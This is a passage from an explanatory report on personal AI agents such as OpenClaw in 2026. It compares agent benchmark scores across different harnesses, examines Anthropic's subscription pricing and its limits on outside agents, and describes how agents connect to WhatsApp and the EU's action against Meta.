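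These changes could have happened with little influence from OpenClaw if better models made such agents possible for everyone at about the same time. Company executives tend to favour this explanation. On 2 September, six days before Muse appeared, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that improvements in the latest Muse Spark model would help with personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Zuckerberg had said in April that his product team was "unlocked" once Meta had a strong model of its own, after building prototypes on other companies' models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a similar change in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He said that agents used to depend on people writing a connector for each service, but a model that can use a computer well enough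 can fill in the forms itself.

These executives were promoting their models, so they had a reason to credit them. But their explanation also fits OpenClaw, which became popular running on Claude Opus 4.5 while Anthropic was building Cowork on the same model. Google also announced Spark on the same day as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model behind it. That timing is only modest support, since companies often launch new products alongside new models.

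Better models made it possible for four companies to build agents that work for hours, and OpenClaw gave those companies evidence that ordinary people would trust an agent with their email. OpenClaw's users bought spare computers, typed commands they barely understood, and gave a program with well-known security problems access to their accounts. This showed how much people wanted an assistant, which no benchmark could have measured.

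If OpenClaw had never become popular, Anthropic would probably still have extended scheduling to Cowork and moved it to the cloud, perhaps a few months later, because it had been adding similar features since 2025. Google and OpenAI would probably still have released something like Spark and dots. The clearest signs of OpenClaw's influence are smaller changes, such as Claude Code's ability to take instructions over iMessage and Meta's effort to save people from having to use the terminal.

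## Do agents work better when the model's maker also writes their software?

Claude Cowork, Gemini Spark, Muse and dots each run only on their own maker's models. Customers would benefit from that restriction if a model did better work in its maker's harness, as Thompson argued in March. Researchers can test this by giving the same model the same tasks in two harnesses. The difference in score is the harness gap. Changing the model while keeping the harness gives the model gap, which helps show whether the harness gap is big enough to matter.

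### The two gaps on everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 tasks based on real requests to personal assistants. In one task, the agent has to pick a restaurant that four friends can all reach, afford and eat at. The agent works from 180 files, including a saved web page that wrongly lists one restaurant as open. Each pairing of model and harness attempted every task nine times in November 2026, and an attempt passed only if it met every requirement. Koc is OpenClaw's chief architect and several of his co-authors maintain the project, so they have an interest in how it scores.

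The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed for the six models that ran in their own maker's harness (Claude Code for Claude and Codex for GPT). Pi and Hermes are two other independent harnesses.

| Model | Maker's harness | OpenClaw | Better of Pi and Hermes | Maker's lead over OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.3 | +2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0 | 60.0 | 65.3 | +3.0 |
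| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.6 | 63.0 | 64.7 | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.6 | 49.3 | 49.3 | −3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9 | 37.4 | 36.9 | +4.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.3 | 20.3 | 19.7 | +1.0 |

Claude Fable 5.2 passed 63.0% of attempts in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 60.0% in OpenClaw. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.7 points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code. The choice of model made a larger difference than the harness, since Opus 5.5 passed only 49.3% of attempts in OpenClaw, 10.7 points below Fable. An OpenClaw user with Fable would therefore lose more than three times as much by switching to Opus 5.5 as they would gain by moving to Claude Code.

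On average across the six models, the maker's harness scored 1.3 points higher than OpenClaw. That could easily be chance, because OpenClaw scored higher with some of the models and scores typically varied by about 2 points between repeated attempts. Four of the six models also did better in at least one of the three independent harnesses than in their maker's, although comparing against three makes it more likely that one will come out ahead by luck.

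Scores differ much less among the best models. In OpenClaw, the top four were within 3.0 points of each other, so changing the harness could help as much as switching between them. Koc and colleagues calculate that, across the 11 models that ran in every harness, the choice of model accounts for 96% of the variation in scores and the choice of harness for less than 1%. Among the five best models, the shares are 66% and 17%.

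The ranking of harnesses also depends on how attempts are scored. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Most of the others failed only because they did not name the files behind the decision. When Koc and colleagues dropped the requirements about naming sources and spotting outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first and OpenClaw fell from first to fourth, with only 1.5 points separating them.

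Earlier tests of OpenClaw used models that their makers have since replaced. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.1 in OpenClaw and 69.8 in Codex on 274 general tasks. Scores for nine of the models varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points across seven harnesses, but Qwen's varied by 39.2. In *WildClawBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 19 models in OpenClaw, with 62.2%. It also came top in *RealClawBench* (2026), with 65.8% on 281 tasks drawn from real OpenClaw sessions, while the two cheapest models scored more than 20 points below the leaders.

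### Coding tests

The best results for the makers come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. It lists six models in both their maker's harness and the benchmark's own, Terminus 2. Claude Code beat Terminus 2 by 2.7 to 4.3 points with three Claude models, and Codex beat it by 5.2 points with GPT-5.5. Google's harness led by 0.4 points with one Gemini model and trailed by 8.1 with another. Each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so most of these leads mean little alone, but it is harder to attribute to chance that Anthropic's and OpenAI's harnesses led in all four of their comparisons.

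Some older gaps were much larger. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% in Codex and 54.8% in Terminus 2. Thompson made the argument in March, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4's successor in April, so it fits the numbers of the time. But GitHub, which Microsoft owns, tested GPT-5.4 in its own harness, which accepts more than 20 models, and found that the model performed about as well there as in Codex across five benchmarks. GitHub sells that harness, so it is not a neutral judge. Still, its result suggests that much of the 22-point gap arose because Terminus 2 suited GPT-5.4 badly, and that a company other than OpenAI could close the gap.

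By autumn, the gap had almost disappeared for OpenAI's newer model. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% in Codex, according to Snorkel AI, and 87.3% in Terminus 2, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). The comparison is rough because different evaluators ran the two tests.

Faulty tasks can even change which harness scores higher. The benchmark's maintainers repaired 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1, including some that had allowed too little time or memory for a correct solution to finish. With Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code scored 4.9 points below Terminus 2 before the repairs and 6.3 points above it afterwards.

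METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, expected sceptics to ask whether its own simple harnesses held models back. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product significantly lengthened a model's "time horizon" compared with METR's harnesses. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. When METR resampled its results many times to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex in 14.5% with GPT-5. These models are now several generations old. METR also points out that people usually check on Claude Code and Codex as they work, whereas its tests ran them without a user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although nobody was there to reply.

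A fair comparison also needs to show how much scores vary when the same setup is run again. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran the same pairings of model and harness on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did switching the harness, while switching the model changed 26%.

Their results for Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, are among the most useful on this question. It passed 95.1% of 391 other tasks in Claude Code, and 93.1% and 93.4% in two independent harnesses. Claude Code's lead was plausibly between about 0 and 4 percentage points. On the 45 hard tasks, the model passed 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in one independent harness and 38 in the other.

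*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps but ran each task only once. With Claude Opus 5, which has since been replaced, Claude Code beat the best independent harness by 3.5 and 1.1 points on two sets of tasks and lost by 7.9 points, or 5 of 63 tasks, on a third. Codex was not the best harness for GPT-6 Astra on any of the three.

### How a harness helps or harms a model

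Independent harnesses differ greatly from one another. On the set of 63 tasks, Li and colleagues found that Claude scored 57% in OpenHands and 30% in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra scored 49% in OpenHands and 60% in Pi. Testing the models in only one of these harnesses would have led to the wrong conclusion about which was better in the other.

Much of the difference came from how a harness reports failure. In one task, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had to move some text in an image. In both Pi and another harness, openJiuwen, it ran a script that opened an image editor but never closed it. Pi set no time limit on commands, so the command ran until the task's 40-minute limit. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported this to the model, which then found the problem and finished the task. Any programmer can add a time limit, so this kind of advantage does not depend on having trained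 the model.

### Training a model on its own tools

Only the lab that makes a closed model like Claude can train it in the harness it will be sold with, and experiments on small open models show that this training has a real effect.

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested a model that its makers had trained in the OpenHands harness. It solved 49.7% of tasks there but only 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines. Without that training, the model scored 25.2% in OpenHands and 14.0% in mini-SWE-agent, a much smaller drop. Another model scored 8.4% in a third harness, largely because the harness could not parse the format of its tool calls.

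Developing the harness alongside the model can make the model depend on it more. In *CoTrace* (2026), one trained model solved 24.7% of coding tasks in an outside harness, where the original model solved 34.7%. The trained model solved 35.0% in the harness adapted to it. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports that a small model scored up to 7.7 points lower without the tools developed during its training.

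The largest models show less sign of this. Only one of the three Claude models in the table, Sonnet 5.5, did best in Claude Code, although all three should have if Anthropic's training tied Claude closely to it. In the same test, Claude Code was also the best harness for three models Anthropic didn't make, Kimi K3.1 Pro and two DeepSeek models. One likely explanation is that the labs sell their models to many outside companies, so they have good reason to train them to work in unfamiliar harnesses.

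An independent harness can also adapt to each model. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) recommends offering each model family the tools it tends to use because of its training. Outsiders can also train a model themselves if it is open. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which training improved one model by 0.6 points in its maker's harness and by 22.6 points in Codex.

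### Caching and early access

A harness sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. Caching lets the company running the model reuse its work on any opening stretch of text that has not changed. A lab that writes its own harness could arrange the text to make the most of this, but Li and colleagues found the highest cache use in openJiuwen, an independent framework. There, 94% to 99% of the input came from the cache, compared with 49% to 77% for the other harnesses. Caching mainly makes an agent cheaper and faster, and does little for the quality of its answers.

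Early access lets a lab's engineers adjust their harness before a model is on sale. None of these comparisons measures how much that helps, but the advantage may not last long. Eight days after Claude Fable 5's release, Terminus 2 was already within 2.7 points of Claude Code on Terminal-Bench when both ran that model. Outsiders sometimes get early access too. Meta, which decides who gets such access, let Koc and colleagues test its Muse Wonder Full model through a private connection.

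### OpenClaw borrows OpenAI's harness

OpenClaw's developers have partly accepted the case for integration. When a user chooses an OpenAI model, OpenClaw now lets Codex run the steps by default. The developers say their harness had been translating between its own methods and those OpenAI was building, and that models had to choose between duplicate tools. Steinberger works for OpenAI, which may have made the decision easier. But Hermes offers the same arrangement as an option, according to Nous Research's *Codex App-Server Runtime*.

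If Koc and colleagues kept OpenClaw's default, its scores with GPT models in the table above partly measure Codex. The scores with the three Claude models don't have this problem, and they show the same average lead for the maker's harness, 1.3 points.

OpenClaw's developers also copy what they learn from Codex. Codex lets a model search for a tool when it needs one, so the harness doesn't have to describe every tool at the start. The developers began testing the same method in OpenClaw's own harness for models from other companies. Skills are just as easy to copy, and they explain much of OpenClaw's success in *MacAgentBench*. With Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw completed 89.4% of the tasks for which it had a ready-made skill, compared with 55.9% for a basic agent. On tasks without a ready-made skill, OpenClaw did worse than the basic agent with five of the eight models.

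### What the scores leave out

Most of these tests involve programming, where a model can often run its code to see whether it works. An assistant asked to rebook a dentist appointment has no such check. The tests also use Claude Code and Codex, which are programming tools, as stand-ins for the makers' assistants. Koc and colleagues name Meta's Muse harness only as a candidate for a future comparison.

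Researchers also do the setup that OpenClaw users have to do themselves. Liu and Han point out that in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of OpenClaw and similar harnesses on coding tasks, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. That difference is far larger than any lead a maker's harness has in these tests, so a person who connects OpenClaw badly could lose much more performance than they would gain by choosing the best harness.

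An agent with a good average score can also be unreliable. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts in ShellBench, but it passed all three attempts at the same setting only 48.8% of the time. Codex was more consistent than OpenClaw with this model, at 54.7% against 47.7%, while OpenClaw was more consistent than Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, at 32.3% against 26.0%. Even these figures come from short tasks, most of which took a few minutes. *Claw-Anything* (2026), which simulates a longer stream of events across several devices, reports that current models do worse as they have to keep track of more of a person's life, and that they are especially weak at acting without being asked.

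Every harness in ShellBench starts with the same files, so the scores are evidence about whether a lab should write the harness for its own model, but not about whether the company holding a person's data will have the better assistant.

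## Who sets the price of the model

Claude does about as well in OpenClaw as in Anthropic's own Claude Code, but in April 2026 it suddenly became much more expensive to use in OpenClaw. Anthropic sells both the model and a competing agent, so it decides what users of either agent pay for Claude.

### Why an always-on agent is expensive

A person might send a model dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, according to Axios, while an autonomous coding agent can generate thousands of requests. Each request is also long because the harness resends the whole context.

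If the context is 20,000 tokens and the agent takes 20 steps to move a dentist appointment, the model reads 400,000 tokens. OpenClaw's *Anthropic* documentation from November 2026 lists the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million tokens read, so the reading alone costs $1.60. Caching cuts this to about 18 cents, because Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes but only $0.20 per million each time the model reuses it.

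Five-minute storage doesn't help with OpenClaw's half-hourly checks. At the same 20,000 tokens each, 48 checks a day would cost $3.84 at the full rate, or about $115 a month, even if the agent never finds anything to do.

A flat subscription hides these costs from the user. Anthropic sells individual plans for $20 to $200 a month with usage limits, and it can afford generous limits as long as most subscribers stay well below them. Most people do because they use Claude for only part of the day, but OpenClaw can keep working when they stop. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) reported that some subscribers were using hundreds or even thousands of dollars' worth of tokens beyond what they paid. Anthropic was covering the difference, which made OpenClaw cheap for those subscribers.

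By contrast, ServiceNow and Uber, which pay by the token, had spent their AI token budgets for the whole year by May, according to a report by The Information that Axios cited.

### Anthropic's terms in 2026

Anthropic had begun to limit outside agents before April. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, a change on Anthropic's servers early in the year stopped OpenClaw and several coding tools from working with Claude subscriptions. In mid-February, Anthropic also changed its written terms. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026) reported that people could no longer use a subscription login in an outside agent. After programmers protested, Anthropic said that nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex.

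Claude subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw on Saturday 4 April. Boris Cherny of Claude Code had announced the change on X late the previous evening. Subscribers could still use Claude in OpenClaw, but only at metered prices. They could connect it with an API key, which gives a program direct access to Anthropic's pay-as-you-go service, or turn on "extra usage" in their Claude account. Anthropic offered each subscriber a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, which they had to claim by 17 April, and up to 30% off prepaid bundles of extra usage, as TechRadar reported. Subscribers who objected to the new terms could ask for a refund.

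For some weeks, it was unclear whether OpenClaw could still use a subscription indirectly, by starting Claude Code on the user's computer and passing it instructions. OpenClaw's developers announced in April that Anthropic's staff had told them this was allowed again. Peter Steinberger then said on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that the arrangement "should work in theory but doesn't in practice" and that Anthropic was still blocking parts of OpenClaw's standing instructions.

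In May, Anthropic announced a compromise. From 15 June, each plan would include a separate monthly credit for outside agents and other automated use, worth $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. Anthropic would charge automated use against the credit at metered prices, and unused credit would expire at the end of the month. Lydia Hallie of Anthropic pointed out that the subscription price would stay the same. Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, told its users that heavy use of agents would cost them much more.

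On 15 June, Anthropic said that it had suspended the credit about two hours after starting it, according to 凤凰网科技. In November, Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) still described the change as paused and confirmed that use in third-party apps draws on a subscriber's ordinary limits. An OpenClaw user with a Claude subscription therefore no longer has to pay by the token, provided they connect in a way that Anthropic allows.

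Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps or sending users' requests through a subscription, but it allows people to sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code. OpenClaw's main subscription route relies on this. It starts the user's own copy of Claude Code, which handles the login without OpenClaw ever reading the login tokens. OpenClaw's developers describe a second route, in which the user creates a long-lived token and pastes it into OpenClaw. That seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rule that developers may not collect or store such tokens.

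Agents that sign in directly may also face different charges. In July, *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a blog post by Invidious Musings, reproduced a warning from the Pi harness that Anthropic would bill Pi usage by the token instead of counting it against the user's plan.

Since 7 October, some subscribers have received a different credit, which they can spend on Claude through an API key, including in OpenClaw. It is worth $100 or $200 a month on the two more expensive individual plans, now called Max and Ultra. The $20 Pro plan doesn't include it, according to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. Unlike the credit in the May plan, it comes on top of the right to use the subscription itself.

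These terms could change again at short notice. Anthropic says it is revising its plan for automated use and may enforce its login rules without warning. OpenClaw's developers tell users to check Anthropic's pages if they need predictable bills.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI kept its subscriptions open to outside agents when Anthropic restricted such agents in February, according to TBPN Digest. By April, people could sign in to several independent coding agents with the subscription they used for Codex. Programmers on Hacker News said OpenAI employees had approved this on social media, but couldn't find an official policy. One developer asked whether a paid app could also use its customers' Codex allowance, and nobody could give a firm answer.

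OpenAI had good commercial reasons to be generous, since it employed Steinberger and unhappy Claude users were potential customers. In May, while programmers were complaining about Anthropic's new credit, Sam Altman offered new business customers two free months of Codex. A former employee of several leading labs told Axios that Anthropic emphasised efficiency, while people at OpenAI assumed Altman could always raise more money for computing.

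OpenAI faces the same costs when an agent runs all day, so it may eventually set similar limits. Its permission is also informal, which makes it easier to withdraw than a published one. In 2026, though, OpenAI's policy let OpenClaw users leave Claude without giving up a flat monthly price.

### One user's bill

A Forrester analyst who had been running OpenClaw on a Claude Max subscription received Anthropic's email in April. The analyst used the agent for exercise coaching, family organising, coding, reviewing documents and summarising large archives. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, the analyst puts the metered cost at $25 to $50 a day.

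Over 30 days, that comes to between $750 and $1,500. Anthropic's most expensive individual subscription cost $200, so the metered price was roughly four to seven and a half times as high. The $200 credit that Anthropic proposed in May would have lasted this user four to eight days.

The analyst admits to being a demanding user, and someone who only asks for a daily summary would pay much less. Heavier use could cost more. At the rate in Heise's one-day test, a month would cost over 16 times as much as the top subscription.

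Some reports gave much larger figures with less evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that some users faced increases of 10 to 50 times, but it didn't identify those users or show their bills. Its estimate of $1,000 to $5,000 for a day's work matches a post on X by Aakash Gupta, whom Axios describes as an AI product manager.

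A multiple also depends on which subscription the bill is compared with. The Forrester analyst's bill was 38 to 75 times the price of a $20 plan, but that plan's limits would probably have stopped the agent long before it did that much work.

### Scarce capacity or foreclosure?

Foreclosure is when a company that controls something its rivals need uses that control to shut them out or worsen their terms. A refinery with its own petrol station could refuse to supply the independent station across the road. It could also charge the independent more for petrol than drivers pay at the refinery's own pumps, which would leave the independent open but give drivers little reason to stop there.

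In January, Anthropic banned developers at xAI, Elon Musk's competing AI lab, from using Claude. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, thinks Anthropic probably wanted to keep xAI from using Claude to improve its own model. After the April change, OpenClaw users could still buy Claude, but they paid by the token, while Claude Cowork users had it under a flat subscription.

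Anthropic blamed a shortage of computing capacity, and there is good evidence that the shortage was real. On 6 May, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth and had seen "something more like 80x growth in revenue and usage". Anthropic had also rationed its own products before April, by tightening the limits on how much subscribers could use in a five-hour session at busy times. In May, after agreeing to rent Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from Musk's merged company, it doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code and dropped the peak-hour reductions.

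Outside agents also seem to have cost Anthropic more for the same amount of work. Cherny said that they made poor use of caching, so Anthropic's computers had to process the same text repeatedly. In the dentist example, that raises the metered price of reading about ninefold. Cherny also said that he had submitted code changes to improve OpenClaw's caching, which suggests that Anthropic was not only trying to drive OpenClaw's users away.

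A shortage explains why Anthropic had to ration Claude, but not why it based the rationing on which software people used. Every subscription already had usage limits. Anthropic could have lowered them for everyone, or counted newly processed text more heavily than text from the cache. Either change would have reduced the load regardless of which agent people used. Instead, Anthropic excluded outside harnesses, beginning with OpenClaw.

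Steinberger's account of the weeks that followed supports the same conclusion. He had turned off OpenClaw's regular checks for people who connected through Claude Code, because the checks used so many tokens. Anthropic still blocked OpenClaw's instructions, and he said people could get around the block by changing a few names. A filter based on names can't distinguish light users from heavy ones. But it is an easy way to find the harness that causes most of the trouble, so its use doesn't prove that Anthropic was trying to weaken a competitor.

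The May credit is harder to explain by scarcity alone. Anthropic announced it after securing Colossus 1 and doubling Claude Code's limits, so Claude Code users got more for their money while users of outside agents faced new metering. The credit would also have applied to Claude Code when a script ran it unattended, which suggests that Anthropic was trying to separate human use from automation. But Cowork's scheduled tasks also run unattended, and Anthropic left Cowork on the ordinary subscription.

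Anthropic's cost records could settle much of this. If the same task costs far more to serve through OpenClaw than through Cowork, a higher price for OpenClaw users is reasonable. If the costs are similar, the higher price looks like a way to protect Cowork. Another test is whether harnesses that use the cache efficiently get better terms. Li and colleagues found an independent harness that drew nearly all its input from the cache, but Anthropic's published rules don't offer such harnesses better terms. Internal messages from before 4 April might also show whether managers were discussing overloaded servers or customers lost to OpenClaw.

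On the public evidence, the shortage probably explains why Anthropic acted in April, and a preference for its own products explains why outside agents bore so much of the burden. The case for foreclosure has weakened since June because subscriptions cover OpenClaw again. Anthropic could still reverse that, and how much harm this would do depends on how easily people can replace Claude.

### Switching to a cheaper model

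The Forrester analyst replaced Claude in OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5, through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. The analyst's costs fell to about a twentieth, which would be $1.25 to $2.50 a day, or roughly $38 to $75 a month.

Open weights give users some protection from a single supplier. Several companies can host the same model and compete on price, and the original developer can't take back a version people have already downloaded. But the developer can stop releasing new versions, so the protection is best for users who are content with the model they have.

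The analyst kept Anthropic's Max subscription for serious coding and gave Kimi the lighter work, which the analyst thought didn't need Opus or even Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-priced model. Dividing the work this way limits what Anthropic can charge for easy tasks but has less effect on the price of difficult ones.

People can also make large savings without leaving Anthropic. OpenClaw's documentation listed these metered prices in November:

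| Claude model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |

For short prompts, Haiku costs a fortieth as much as Opus. The half-hourly checks would cost about $3 a month with Haiku instead of $115 with Opus. OpenClaw already uses Haiku by default for minor background jobs when a user connects to Anthropic.

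Cheaper models make more mistakes, as the *RealClawBench* results showed. At a twentieth of the price, a user can afford to repeat a failed task many times, but this only helps if they notice the failure and can still correct it. That is usually possible with a summary of an archive, but much harder with an email the agent has already sent to the wrong person.

It is unclear how many people moved to open-weight models after April. OpenRouter can count the models its own OpenClaw customers choose, but that count leaves out anyone who signs in with a Claude or ChatGPT subscription or runs a model at home. Its figures would therefore exaggerate the shift away from Claude.

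Running a model at home removes the supplier, but the best open-weight models are too big for most home computers. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and needs around 500 GB of memory even at half a byte per parameter. The analyst's gaming PC had a graphics card with 24 GB. In April, the 256 GB version of the Mac Studio, Apple's high-end desktop, was on back order for about five months, and Apple had stopped selling the 512 GB version. The analyst planned to try Gemma, a much smaller open model from Google, on the gaming PC.

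The analyst also imagined a home AI computer for under $1,000. Compared with paying Anthropic $25 to $50 a day, a $1,000 machine would pay for itself in 20 to 40 days. Compared with renting Kimi, it would take 13 to 27 months, not counting electricity, and the machine would have to run a smaller model. For most people, then, buying hardware only makes sense if they want to keep their data at home or avoid depending on any supplier. Someone who already owns a gaming PC can use it to run a small model for the half-hourly checks for little more than the cost of electricity.

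## Who controls access to messages, accounts and devices

Someone who runs a small model on a gaming PC can use an agent without a lab's permission, but the agent still needs access to messages and accounts on other companies' services. If the companies behind WhatsApp, Gmail and a dentist's booking page can block OpenClaw, it will be of little use however well it performs.

### Four routes into a service

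OpenClaw can reach an outside service by four routes, and another company can narrow or close each of them.

| Route | How the agent gets in | How a company can limit or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Official programming interface (API) | The service gives the agent a key or token with set permissions, as Google does for Gmail | Cancel the key, charge for use, cap the number of requests or change the terms |
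| The user's own login | The agent connects as one of the user's devices, as OpenClaw does on WhatsApp | Change the connection method, log the device out or suspend the user's account |
| A controlled browser | The agent clicks and types on the website as the user would | Add tests that programs fail, block automated browsing or sue |
| The operating system | The agent reads files or the screen with permissions the user grants | Restrict those permissions in an update |

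With an official interface, the service can identify the program making each request and limit what it does. This route is the safest for the user but also the easiest for the service to refuse. The other routes rely on access the user already has. To keep OpenClaw off its booking page, the clinic would have to tell the agent's clicks from a patient's, and it would lock out any real patients it mistook for the agent. But a service that catches an agent using someone's own login can suspend that person's account, which is much worse for the user than losing a key to the official interface.

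On a Mac, a user can let OpenClaw read the files where Apple's Messages app stores conversations, which is how it could see the brother's question about the iPad. On an iPhone, Apple doesn't let one app read another's messages, even if the user wants it to.

### How OpenClaw connects to WhatsApp

According to OpenClaw's *WhatsApp* documentation, the Gateway connects through WhatsApp Web, the system that lets people use their account on a computer. The user scans a code with their phone, and WhatsApp then treats the Gateway as another of the user's linked devices. Baileys, an open-source library that imitates Meta's web app, makes the connection. OpenClaw doesn't use WhatsApp's official interface, the WhatsApp Business Platform, which companies use to exchange messages with customers.

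The developers call this connection "production-ready", but they cannot guarantee that Meta permits it. WhatsApp's (2026) European terms, which took effect in August, forbid reverse engineering the service, using it by automated means "in impermissible or unauthorized manners", and offering unauthorised software that works in substantially the same way as WhatsApp. Baileys was built by reverse engineering, so OpenClaw's connection probably breaches these terms, even if someone uses it only to manage their own messages.

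WhatsApp has long enforced such rules against spammers. In 2019, it said that automated messaging had always broken its terms, according to Madhyamam's *WhatsApp's term violations bring legal troubles*. NDTV reported at the time that WhatsApp was banning more than two million accounts a month for bulk or automated behaviour. These bans show that WhatsApp looks for automation and acts on what it finds, but they don't show how likely an OpenClaw user is to lose an account, because a person whose agent sends a few messages a day looks very different from a spammer.

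A suspended user could no longer message people on WhatsApp, and the terms forbid them to open another account without permission. In Europe, WhatsApp normally has to warn users before ending their accounts for a breach, but it can suspend an account if it reasonably believes the user has broken the rules. Giving the agent its own phone number would protect the user's main account. The agent would then see only messages sent to that number, not the user's own conversations.

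### Meta's ban on rival assistants

Until January 2026, people could use WhatsApp to message ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, which companies offered through the WhatsApp Business Platform. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would end this access, and its new terms took effect on 15 January. PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* (2026) reported that the terms bar "AI Providers" from offering general-purpose assistants through the platform. A clause quoted by 9to5Mac lets Meta decide "in its sole discretion" which technologies count.

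Businesses can still use AI on WhatsApp to serve their own customers. *WhatsApp AI policy in 2026*, by Sarram (2025), whose company sells such agents, gives the example of a clinic's agent that answers questions about appointments. A clinic can therefore use an AI agent on WhatsApp to rebook patients, but in most countries no company can offer patients a general assistant there that deals with the clinic for them.

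Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built its own assistant into WhatsApp, and on 25 November 2025 it widened the case to cover the new terms, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*. In December, it imposed interim measures, temporary orders meant to prevent harm while a case continues. Brazil's authority, CADE, also ordered Meta to suspend the policy. In January, Meta exempted Italian phone numbers and then Brazilian ones, Sarram reports. The European Commission was the third to act, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*.

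In March, Meta offered to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp across Europe for a fee. Sarram puts the fee at roughly 6 to 15 US cents for each message an assistant sent. At ten messages a day, each user would have cost an assistant's maker $18 to $45 a month, which is about as much as a $20 subscription brings in, or more. Meta dropped the fee on 13 May, initially by offering one free month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

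On 9 June, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore the free access that rivals had before October 2025. Meta's fee for access was "in practice equivalent to the previous access ban", according to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said that Meta seemed to expect to use WhatsApp's reach to help its own assistant and "foreclose rivals". The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, according to Ribera's *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover. Meta said it would appeal, according to Chan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026).

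The order rests on what the Commission believes "at first sight". The main investigation has no deadline, and Bloomberg (2026) reported that it now covers Italy too. To win it, the Commission will have to show that rivals need the Business Platform, not just that they find it attractive, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*. The law firm also notes that a court suspended the Commission's interim measures in a 2001 case against IMS Health, and that the Commission later withdrew them.

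Meta argues that people can find assistants in app stores, on websites and in operating systems, according to Total Telecom's *Let third party AI assistants access WhatsApp, EU tells Meta*. OpenClaw partly supports this argument, because it became popular without the Business Platform and its users can give it instructions in a browser. But its early users were willing to type commands into a terminal. A company that wants to reach people who would never do that has much more reason to want to be in an app they already open every day.

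In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), updated on 15 October, allows general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it. They can operate free of charge in Italy and the rest of the European Economic Area and, since 15 October, in Türkiye. In Brazil, they have to pay for each message.

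In the United States, Muse works in WhatsApp, but the ban still prevents rival companies from offering a general-purpose assistant through the Business Platform. In Europe, where the order protects rivals, the Commission's case is about Meta's chatbot, Meta AI.

### Load, fraud and other people's messages

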